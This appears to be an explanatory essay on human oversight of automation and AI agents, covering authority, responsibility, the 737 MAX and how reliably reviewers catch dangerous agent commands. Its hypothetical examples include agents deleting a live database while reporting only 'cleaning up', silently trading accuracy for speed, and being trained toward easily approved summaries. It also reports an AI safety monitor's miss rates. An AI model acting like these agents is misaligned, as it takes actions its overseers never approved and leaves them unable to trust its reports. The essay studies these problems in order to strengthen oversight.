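Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw developed a method that starts from what people and machines need from each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines capacity as everything an individual needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. An individual who lacks part of this is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships that the parties use to manage these dependencies. A dependency is "hard" if the joint activity can't go ahead without the help, and "soft" if the help would only improve it.

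A remedy for one dependency can create another. A blind person who needs help with navigation can get a guide dog, but then has to control where the dog leads. Dekker and Woods criticized substitution for the same effect, and the method requires designers to look for it from the start.

For each step of a job, the designer asks who could do it, who could help, and what each must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Christoffersen and Woods had already singled out observability and directability in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002). Observability means people can see what a machine is doing and will do next, which depends heavily on the design of its displays. Directability means they can easily redirect it while it works.

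In one step of the price-rounding job, the agent can search all the shop's code, but the engineer remembers that an outside accounting firm also receives the prices every night through a program that isn't in that code.

| Question | Answer for this step |
|---|---|
| What is the step? | Find everything that the new rounding rule could break |
| What capacity does it need? | Searching the code, and knowing which outside programs use the prices |
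| Can the agent do it? | Only in part, because it has no access to the accounting program |
| Can the engineer help? | Yes, and the agent can't complete the step without this help (a hard dependency) |
| Can the engineer do it alone? | Yes, but slowly, and the agent's search would make it faster and more reliable (a soft dependency) |
| What must be observable? | Which places the agent has searched and which it could not reach |
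| What must be predictable? | That the agent will ask about outside programs before it drafts the change |
| What must be directable? | The engineer can add the accounting program at any point, and the agent revises its plan |

Fitts's list would have assigned the search to the agent and the judgment to the engineer, who would then have received a finished draft with no sign that the search had missed anything. The table turns the engineer's knowledge into a requirement that the agent report what it could not reach, early enough for the engineer to fill the gap. The designer has to keep that report short because it adds to what the engineer must read.

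The method addresses part of de Winter and Dodou's complaint by identifying which arrangements are feasible, but the designer still has to choose among them. A full analysis is laborious because it repeats these questions for every step. An AI agent often chooses its own steps, so a designer would have to analyse kinds of steps in advance and accept that the analysis will miss some.

Johnson's group used the method in the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams controlled simulated robots through three disaster-response tasks, and the group's team came first. The result is encouraging, but the teams also differed in their software, robot skills and practice, so it is unclear how much the method contributed to the win.

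### Changing the division during the work

Even a good division of work may not suit every stage of a job. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who accepts an AI assistant's suggestions quickly, checks them more carefully after finding errors, and relaxes again as the assistant proves reliable. The division of work changes without anyone planning it.

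Engineers have designed two ways to change the division of work deliberately. In adaptive automation the machine changes it, and in adaptable automation the person does. For example, an AI agent is adaptive if it asks for approval only when it estimates that an action is risky. A setting that lets the engineer choose which actions need approval is adaptable.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, such as an event, a drop in the person's performance, or a physical sign of overload. US fighter aircraft have such a system, which takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. The National Academies report that it has saved several lives but may make pilots complacent.

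Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared automation that changes with fixed automation or manual work. On average, automation that changes improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, safety measures such as noticing critical events by 0.30 and trust by 0.40, and reduced workload by 0.50. The safety studies mostly used laboratory measures of awareness and responses to failures, since they could rarely count accidents.

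These averages do not show that adaptive automation is better than adaptable automation, because Johnson included both kinds in the group with changing automation. Some of the gain may also come from having any automation, since some comparisons were with manual work. Only two studies tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference in skill, and the other found a slight decline.

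The choice of trigger seems to matter. Triggers based on the person's state gave the largest gains, and those based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent. In experiments by the psychologist Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, performance triggers sometimes made people feel more overloaded, tired and anxious than event triggers or adaptable control did. People can feel reprimanded when a machine steps in after a small error, especially if they were about to correct it.

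Direct comparisons tend to favour adaptable automation. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that it generally led to lower workload, better performance and greater user satisfaction, though there were few studies. People who make the change themselves can prepare for it. However, Sauer's group found no clear advantage for either kind in the main task when stress was low, and other researchers have found that people can become too busy to change the setting. Those people may need the help most, since a person in an opportunistic or scrambled mode has little time to reorganise the work.

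A "playbook" reduces that burden. The person picks a ready-made pattern of behaviour, as a sports captain calls a play, and the machine works out the details within agreed limits. Studies with drones found that this lowered workload, even in conditions the plays were not written for. Some researchers recommend combining the two approaches, so that the person normally decides and the machine steps in when there isn't time.

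### Charting who controls what

When the division of work can change, a designer needs a record of when it changes and at what level. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) sets out the Joint Control Framework, which records this in a notation that looks like a musical score. The score has six lines, one for each level of control, and time runs from left to right. The levels resemble the four layers of Hollnagel's Extended Control Model, but targeting is split in two and a new top level covers recognising what kind of situation this is. The instructions below are examples for a system that manages drones over a city.

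| Level | What it concerns | A possible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Treat this flight as an emergency transport |
| 5. Effects | Overall goals | Keep the hospital supplied today |
| 4. Values | Priorities and trade-offs | Allow less congestion, even if deliveries are late |
| 3. Generic | Types of plan | Hold drones on the ground instead of rerouting them |
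| 2. Implementations | Fitting the plan to the case | Delay departures from the north by five minutes |
| 1. Physical | Particular objects | Refuse this drone permission to take off |

The analyst marks the points on the lines where a person or machine receives information, makes a decision, or acts. When an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to land, most of the information, such as the aircraft's position on the radar and the state of the runway, is at level 1, but the decision that the aircraft is ready to land is at level 6. With so little automation, the controller has to work up from the details to their meaning.

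Lundberg and Johansson also charted a prototype for drone traffic. The operator watches a map of congestion, decides that the congestion is too high, and sets a lower limit. All three points are at level 4, and the automation decides which drones must stay on the ground. If the operator doubts those decisions and starts overruling them one drone at a time, the operator's points drop to level 1, and the chart shows when the work became manual control. A machine can also briefly control people. When a cockpit warning orders the pilots to pull up, they have no real alternative to obeying.

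A chart of the price-rounding job could show a similar mismatch. The engineer begins at levels 5 and 4 by asking for invoices that match the basket and saying that accuracy matters more than speed. The agent plans the change and starts editing the files. Halfway through, it finds that the new rule would slow down the checkout and chooses a faster but less accurate one, which is a decision at level 4. If the engineer sees only approval prompts for single edits, the engineer's information and actions are all at level 1. The engineer can reject any edit but has to infer from the code that the agent has changed the priorities. Showing the engineer the conflict between speed and accuracy in a prompt would return the level 4 decision to the engineer.

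The framework describes control, but evidence that it leads to better designs is still lacking. As of 2020, its developers had not taken it through a complete design cycle or measured how much effort it required. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues later used a simplified version with operators in air, sea and rail traffic control, charting one difficult episode in each (*Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, 2024). In all three episodes, a problem arose when operators had to shift from watching overall traffic to dealing with a particular developing situation.

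The charts differed more in what an action could achieve. An air traffic controller can order a pilot to change course, but a vessel traffic officer can only give a ship information and advice, because its master remains responsible for steering it safely.

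## Who may override, and who answers for the result

A ship's master can ignore a traffic officer's advice and answers for the ship either way. The master has both authority, which is the right and the practical power to decide, and responsibility, which is having to answer for the outcome. When a machine produces the decision and a person has to sign it, that person may have responsibility without authority.

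### Woods's double-bind

Woods described the problem in 1985 for the expert systems of the time. In the design he had in mind, the program asks for data, the user supplies it, and the program returns a solution. The user then acts on the solution or overrides it. Woods argued that this arrangement puts the user in a double-bind:

1. The user is responsible for the outcome.
2. In principle the user also has authority, because the user can override the program.
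3. In practice the user can only accept or reject a finished answer. The user had little part in reaching it, so can't easily correct one step and keep the rest.
4. Overriding the program wrongly may cost the user more than following it wrongly. A user in that position stops overriding, whatever the circumstances, and gives up the decision.
5. A user who refuses to give up the decision may end up rejecting everything, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call the program unreliable.

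When a case is referred to a human specialist, the specialist usually takes over both the authority and the responsibility, and becomes the one who solves the problem. A program takes over much of the deciding, but the person using it remains responsible.

Suppose a diagnostic aid returns a diagnosis of pneumonia from a patient's symptoms, but the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. If treating either condition by mistake would be equally harmful, the doctor should overrule the aid whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

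The hospital's reaction to mistakes can change when a doctor overrules a decision aid. Colleagues will say that anyone would have done the same if the doctor wrongly follows the aid, but there will be an inquiry if the doctor wrongly overrules it. Suppose the doctor's penalty is 1 for the first mistake and 9 for the second. If p is the probability that the aid is wrong, the expected penalty is p for following it and 9 × (1 − p) for overruling it. A doctor who minimizes this penalty overrules the aid only when p is above 0.9, so a doctor who is 80% sure that the aid is wrong will still follow it.

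Doctors at a hospital that mainly blames them for trusting machines have the same formal right to overrule the aid, but the result is the opposite. With the penalties reversed, the threshold for overruling drops to a 0.1 chance that the aid is wrong. If the aid is wrong in 15% of cases and the doctor can't tell which, the doctor will reject every answer.

In medicine, Step 3 is the easiest step to dispute, because a doctor can often order a scan, consult a colleague, or treat for both conditions until the results arrive. The bind is harder to escape when there is no time for a scan, or when the aid decides which facts count. Woods quoted a 1983 suggestion that programs should let doctors report the facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them. This would have made doctors feel more involved without giving them more authority.

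Woods argued from a hypothetical program, although he cited earlier reports of the same bind with simpler decision aids and with automated industrial control. He also considered having users reach their own answer before comparing it with the machine's, but objected that this duplicates the work and doesn't remove the bind, since the user must still choose when the answers differ. He preferred to treat the machine's output as evidence, like a witness's testimony, for a person who is still working on the decision. This approach helps only if the person can recognise bad evidence.

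### Matching ability, authority, control and responsibility

A doctor with full authority would still be in trouble without the time or skill to use it. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, include this in a wider account of how four properties should match:

- *Ability* is having the skill, knowledge, tools and time to see what is happening, choose an action and carry it out.
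- *Authority* is what a person or machine may do, including whether it may change who has control.
- *Control* is influencing a situation strongly enough to keep it the way the controlling party wants.
- *Responsibility* begins as a duty that someone assigns in advance and ends as a judgement about who should answer for the result.

Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Whoever has more control should bear more responsibility. For example, when a parent crosses a road with a small child, the parent judges traffic better, decides when to cross, and answers for any accident.

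| What is missing | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A person may act, and must answer for the result, but can't act well enough | A car hands control back to its driver one second before a crash |
| Authority | A person sees the error but may not correct it | A nurse notices that a pump is giving too high a dose, but only a pharmacist may change the setting |
| Control | Several parties could act, but none does | A driver thinks the car is braking, while the car leaves the braking to the driver |
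| Responsibility | Someone can change the outcome without answering for it | A supplier alters a diagnostic aid overnight under a contract that makes the hospital liable for every error |

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named the position of a person who is blamed for a failure they could barely influence. A person in a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

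The matching rule is more a checklist than a measurement, because no scale exists for comparing ability with responsibility. It can also conflict with the principle that a human should always have final authority. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated cars, engineers let the car brake by itself in emergencies that developed too fast for the driver to respond. The matching rule implies that a driver who can't respond in time should also lose the authority to cancel the braking, but the engineers left drivers that authority because the law required it.

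Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that context determines whether the human must have final authority. They use probability theory to defend letting a machine take over on its own initiative in some cases. That defence assumes the machine has assessed the situation correctly.

### Wrong, strong and silent

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Dekker and Woods examine machines that have a lot of authority and the wrong model of the situation. They begin with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't check whether its model matches the actual world, so it can take the right action for a situation that doesn't exist.

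A machine is "wrong" when its model is mistaken, "strong" when its designers have given it the power to act on that model, and "silent" when people get little sign of what it is doing or why. The combination is dangerous because a strong machine can do more harm with a mistaken model, and its silence makes it harder for people to see the mistake and stop the machine.

An AI agent could have all three properties in an ordinary office. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's database and mistakes the live copy for a test copy. It has permission to delete tables, and its progress report contains only the words "cleaning up". Every deletion would be correct on a test copy.

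### The Boeing 737 MAX

Dekker and Woods's main example involves much simpler software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was a new function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It worked when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. If that sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall, MCAS moved a large surface on the tail to push the nose down. Each push could last about ten seconds, and MCAS could start again five seconds later.

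A Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructed the Lion Air flight second by second. Engineers had replaced the aircraft's left-side sensor the day before the crash. The new sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not detect the error.

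| Time since lift-off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's control column was already shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays soon showed different speeds and altitudes |
| 1:53 | The flaps finished retracting, and an automatic command pushed the nose down for about ten seconds |
| 2:01 | The captain called for the flaps to go out again |
| 4:47 | The flaps were in again, and over the next five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times while the crew brought it back up each time |
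| 10:14 | The first officer took over from the captain |
| 11:14 | The flight data recording ended as the aircraft dived |

The captain's corrections usually lasted at least as long as the MCAS commands, and he kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. KNKT's timeline doesn't record him explaining this to the first officer when he handed over control. In the last minute, MCAS commanded nose-down for about 24 seconds, and the first officer commanded nose-up for about ten. He also pulled on the control column with up to 93 pounds of force.

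The crew could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut electric power to the tail surface, which pilots can then move with a hand wheel. Another crew had used the switches the previous evening, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely. That crew's maintenance report did not mention the switches or the shaking control column.

The Lion Air pilots did not recognise their problem as one these switches could solve. The manuals and training did not mention MCAS, and the aircraft lacked a working alert for disagreement between its two sensors. The pilots saw warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the captain asked for the airspeed checklist. The first officer took more than a minute to find it and then read it aloud while air traffic control kept giving him new headings.

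Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would react much faster. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to this kind of failure within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic", Fortune (2020) reported from the same congressional inquiry.

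The NTSB, the US transport safety board, found that the crews in both accidents had not responded as the assessment assumed. Boeing had tested this assumption in simulators, but HeraldNet reported that the test pilots faced a single alert, whereas a failed sensor sets off many. A draft review at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, found that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but the review also implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

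By the time of the Ethiopian flight, pilots had written instructions on how to respond. The crew used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They restored the electric power to get the nose up, which also restored MCAS.

Investigators disagreed about the cause of the 2019 Ethiopian 737 MAX crash. Ethiopia's final report named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB objected that the crew could have recovered by managing the event properly under existing procedures. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had required instructions for pilots but no formal training.

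Both sides may be right. The switches gave a crew enough power to recover if the crew used them early and kept the speed down, but not later in a fast dive. All three crews that met the fault had the authority to switch the system off, but only one landed. A crew's ability to recover depended on what it knew and how quickly it acted.

Dekker and Woods argue that the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening belonged in the analysis, because they all affected whether the aircraft stayed under control. They think some people defined the system too narrowly when they said afterwards that the automation had not failed, since the software did what its designers intended. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and so that pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals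 and training.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. It would not have covered MCAS, a fixed control rule in an aircraft. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) explain in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that even for AI in aircraft, EU aviation law only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The Lion Air flight is still a good test of the article's list, because investigators know a lot about what the crew could and could not do.

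| What an overseer must be able to do | What the Lion Air crew had |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Manuals and training that did not mention MCAS |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine | No sign of this problem, since the pilots opposed MCAS throughout |
| Interpret the output correctly | Conflicting speeds and altitudes, and no alert that the sensors disagreed |
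| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Switches on the control column that countered MCAS for a few seconds at a time |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Cutoff switches that the crew did not connect with the problem |

A company that had satisfied only the last two rows could have pointed to switches that worked, but the article's first and third requirements would have exposed what was wrong with the design.

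Article 14 divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, and identify any further measures that the deployer should put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

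The article leaves most of the details to these two parties. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the overseer's abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of cases per overseer. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal meaning of effective oversight as still unclear.

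These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that certain EU safety laws already cover. The *National Law Review* reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### When a right to stop is real

A legal right to stop a system may not give practical authority, for quite ordinary reasons. Suppose an official in a benefits office oversees an AI system that recommends whether to pay claims. The official has 150 files to review in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or three minutes for each. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, but overriding it requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes. Ten overrides would take 200 minutes and leave less than two minutes for each of the other files.

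The official is in Woods's double-bind because overriding the system is much more burdensome than accepting its output, even though nobody has forbidden overrides and the system may have every button that Article 14 requires. The office could ease the double-bind by requiring a short reason for both choices, cutting the number of files, and promising not to punish honest overrides that turn out to be mistaken.

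Stopping can also be unsafe. An engineer who halts an AI agent halfway through moving a shop's database may leave some customers' records on the old server and the rest on the new one, with the shop unable to use either. The engineer will therefore hesitate to stop the agent even when something looks wrong. The right to stop becomes more useful if the agent works in stages that it can undo, or keeps the old server running until the move is complete. Article 14 requires that a system can halt in a safe state, but somebody still has to work out what that state is for each job.

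The legal right to override still matters because it gives an overseer grounds to refuse an order to approve everything, and a regulator grounds to question a deployer whose overseers have no time to think. The benefits office would have a hard time defending its schedule if regulators enforced Article 14 and Article 26 with attention to the words "effectively" and "authority", but could defend it easily if they checked only that a button and an overseer exist.

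A nominal overseer can leave the public worse off. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in EU data protection law apply only to fully automated decisions. An organisation may escape these requirements by adding a person to the process, even if that person changes nothing. They also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

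### The case for naming someone

There is a serious case for making a named person responsible even when that person can't control every action, because otherwise everybody involved can deny responsibility. After a robot grabbed and squeezed a boy's finger, one public response quoted by the Modern War Institute was "We have nothing to do with the robot." An injured person needs somebody to question. Stroeve and colleagues also want an AI system's decisions to be traceable to an accountable person or organisation.

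Naming a manager who must answer for a system can also improve decisions before anything goes wrong, because that manager has a reason to ask how the system fails, to demand better tests, and to refuse to use it. Armies have long held commanders responsible for operations even when they could not direct every soldier. The Modern War Institute applies the same thinking to autonomous systems, for which the US Army keeps a human in the loop so that the decision is the commander's own.

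The defence doesn't require the person to have control at the moment of the accident. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash but chose to drink knowing they would drive afterwards. Similarly, a manager who deploys an unreliable AI system can be responsible for an error that nobody could have stopped later.

This argument supports naming the people who made the earlier choices much more strongly than it supports naming whoever happened to be watching when the system failed. The Lion Air captain was formally in command, but he did not choose to make MCAS depend on one sensor or to leave it out of the manual. Naming him would have answered the question of who was responsible, but it would not have made the aircraft easier to control or helped anyone find the design fault.

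In the benefits office, the official could fairly answer for a mistake in a file they had time to examine properly. The manager who set the target of 150 files should answer for mistakes the target made likely, and the provider for faults neither of them could have seen.

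## People as the check on machine output

The official in the benefits office and the engineer who answers an agent's approval prompts are both there to catch the AI system's mistakes. How many mistakes they catch depends on how well they can tell bad output from good, and on how suspicious something has to look before they reject it. Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

### Two decisions in series

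Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed factories, flight decks and control rooms in which a machine monitors the process and alerts a person when something seems wrong. Woods describes the machine and the person as two decision makers in series. When the machine raises an alert, the person weighs it together with the original data before confirming or dismissing it. Drawing on this analysis and another by Robinson and Sorkin, Woods reports that whether the pair does better or worse than the machine alone depends mainly on how readily the machine raises an alert, how busy the person is, and how the person divides their attention.

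Approval prompts put an agent and a person in the same kind of series.

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar and communications, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*. Its advantage is that it separates accuracy from bias and works equally well for a person, a machine or the two together (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, 2000).

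In the simplest version, the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each proposed action is. For both good and harmful actions, these impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 for good actions and higher for harmful ones.

- *Sensitivity* (d) is the distance between the two averages. At zero, harmful actions look exactly like good ones.
- The *criterion* (c) is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer rejects an action. A reviewer with a high criterion needs a lot of evidence to reject, and so approves more.

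If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z, the two rates are:

False rejections = Φ(−c)

Hits = Φ(d − c)

A false rejection is a good action that the reviewer rejects, and a hit is a harmful action that the reviewer catches.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the good actions has a criterion of 1.64. With a sensitivity of 1, the hit rate is Φ(1 − 1.64), or 26%, so the reviewer catches about 5 of the 20.

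| Sensitivity | Good actions rejected, of 980 | Harmful actions caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 (5%) | 5 |
| 1 | 196 (20%) | 11 |
| 2 | 49 (5%) | 13 |
| 2 | 196 (20%) | 18 |

Telling the first reviewer to be stricter would catch 6 more harmful actions but cause 147 more needless rejections. Raising that reviewer's sensitivity to 2, perhaps with a clearer display or more time, would catch 8 more harmful actions without that increase in needless rejections.

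### Why reviewers come to approve almost everything

The reviewer in the first row makes 54 rejections, 49 of them mistaken. Each mistake delays the work, so most of the reviewer's experience teaches them to reject less.

The model gives the criterion that would minimise the total cost of both kinds of mistake:

c = d/2 + ln(β)/d

Here β is the number of good actions per harmful one, multiplied by the loss from a needless rejection and divided by the loss from approving a harmful action. If there are 49 good actions per harmful one, and approving a harmful action causes 49 times the loss of a needless rejection, β is 1. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1 should then set the criterion at 0.5, which catches 14 of the 20 harmful actions and needlessly rejects 302 good ones.

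Suppose the agent improves until only 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful. If the harm from each kind of error and the reviewer's sensitivity stay the same, the best criterion rises to 2.8 and the reviewer's hit rate falls from 69% to 3%. The work is still safer, because the number of harmful actions that get through falls from about six to about two. But the human check now stops almost nothing, even though the reviewer is no less diligent.

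Fatigue is a different problem because a tired reviewer who stops reading loses sensitivity, the ability to tell harmful actions from good ones. At zero sensitivity, the reviewer rejects both at the same rate. A rising approval rate could come from either problem, or from better machines.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

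Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more should have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers also comment less when there is less to criticise, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, so the data fit both explanations.

An experiment can answer questions that a field study can't, because the experimenter knows where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks participants could run but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. After the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of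 35 in the second.

Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in their solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Time spent on a task was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Skill also seemed to matter, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

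A visible failure made participants more alert to silent defects, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had openly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people and differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### What people caught in Claude Code

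The largest test so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests and argues that many users were clicking by reflex.

The 97% figure can't establish this by itself, because a perfect reviewer of the 1,000 actions above would approve 98%. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which is stronger evidence, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. Many users had stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

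Anthropic ran a controlled test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions in place of the user.

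The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the overlap allow a full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and human testers caught six of them. Having these testers approve every command in addition to running auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

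The testers also got worse with repetition. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers rejected, so nobody can work out their sensitivity. If they rejected 3%, as ordinary users do, it was about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6%, the same share as for harmful commands, it was zero. For the same reason, the decline over a session could mean that people stopped reading or that they kept reading but needed more evidence to reject a command.

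The testers may also have cared less than people working on their own projects, where a deleted folder is a real loss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a similar problem across the field, where controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of oversight.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

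Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the automated check, which was itself two decision makers in series. A fast filter flagged doubtful actions, and a slower stage reasoned about those actions. The filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. With the second stage added, the check stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

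The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but also some correct detections. The 17% figure is based on only 52 dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

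Experienced users check fewer of an agent's actions beforehand but step in more often during the work, so they have not necessarily stopped paying attention. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new and in over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of steps in which they interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%.

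### Doctors and unsafe advice

People can be much better at checking machine output than Anthropic's testers. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure.

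The doctors first recorded the doses they would give. They then saw a recommendation presented as an AI system's but written by the researchers, and could revise their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Each doctor saw six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low.

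Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the study's abstract also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Asking for help is sensible, and doctors did so more often when the advice was unsafe, but it isn't the same as stopping the dose.

These rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a low criterion. The criterion suited the experiment, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 20 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who kept the same criterion would catch about 17 of them but also stop 284 safe ones. A hospital would probably not tolerate this for long, and the doctors would have good reason to become less strict.

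Doctors who stopped a safe recommendation were not necessarily wrong, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own initial prescriptions varied widely. The conditions were also favourable, because the doctors had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and every doctor had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's. No group saw the AI's advice first, so the experiment can't show how much that commitment helped.

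The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking worked looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations on it or go back to the chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with what they already had in mind.

### How agent design wears reviewers down

The doctors made six decisions in about 45 minutes, and reviewing was their whole job. A person using an AI agent may face hundreds of prompts while trying to get something else done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this way of working damages the abilities it relies on, or in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

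1. The user has two jobs, which are to finish their own task and to judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe.
2. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and scatters them across an interface built to display the agent's processing.
3. Most prompts are routine, so people answer them quickly and from habit. They can't easily switch to slow, careful thought when an unusual prompt appears.
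4. They adopt shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an account of what it will do, or taking code that passes its tests to be correct.
5. They get less practice at the underlying work, and may lose the skill they need for judging it.
6. If the developer uses approvals as a training signal, hasty approvals count as successes. Training then favours confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve, which makes the next review worse.

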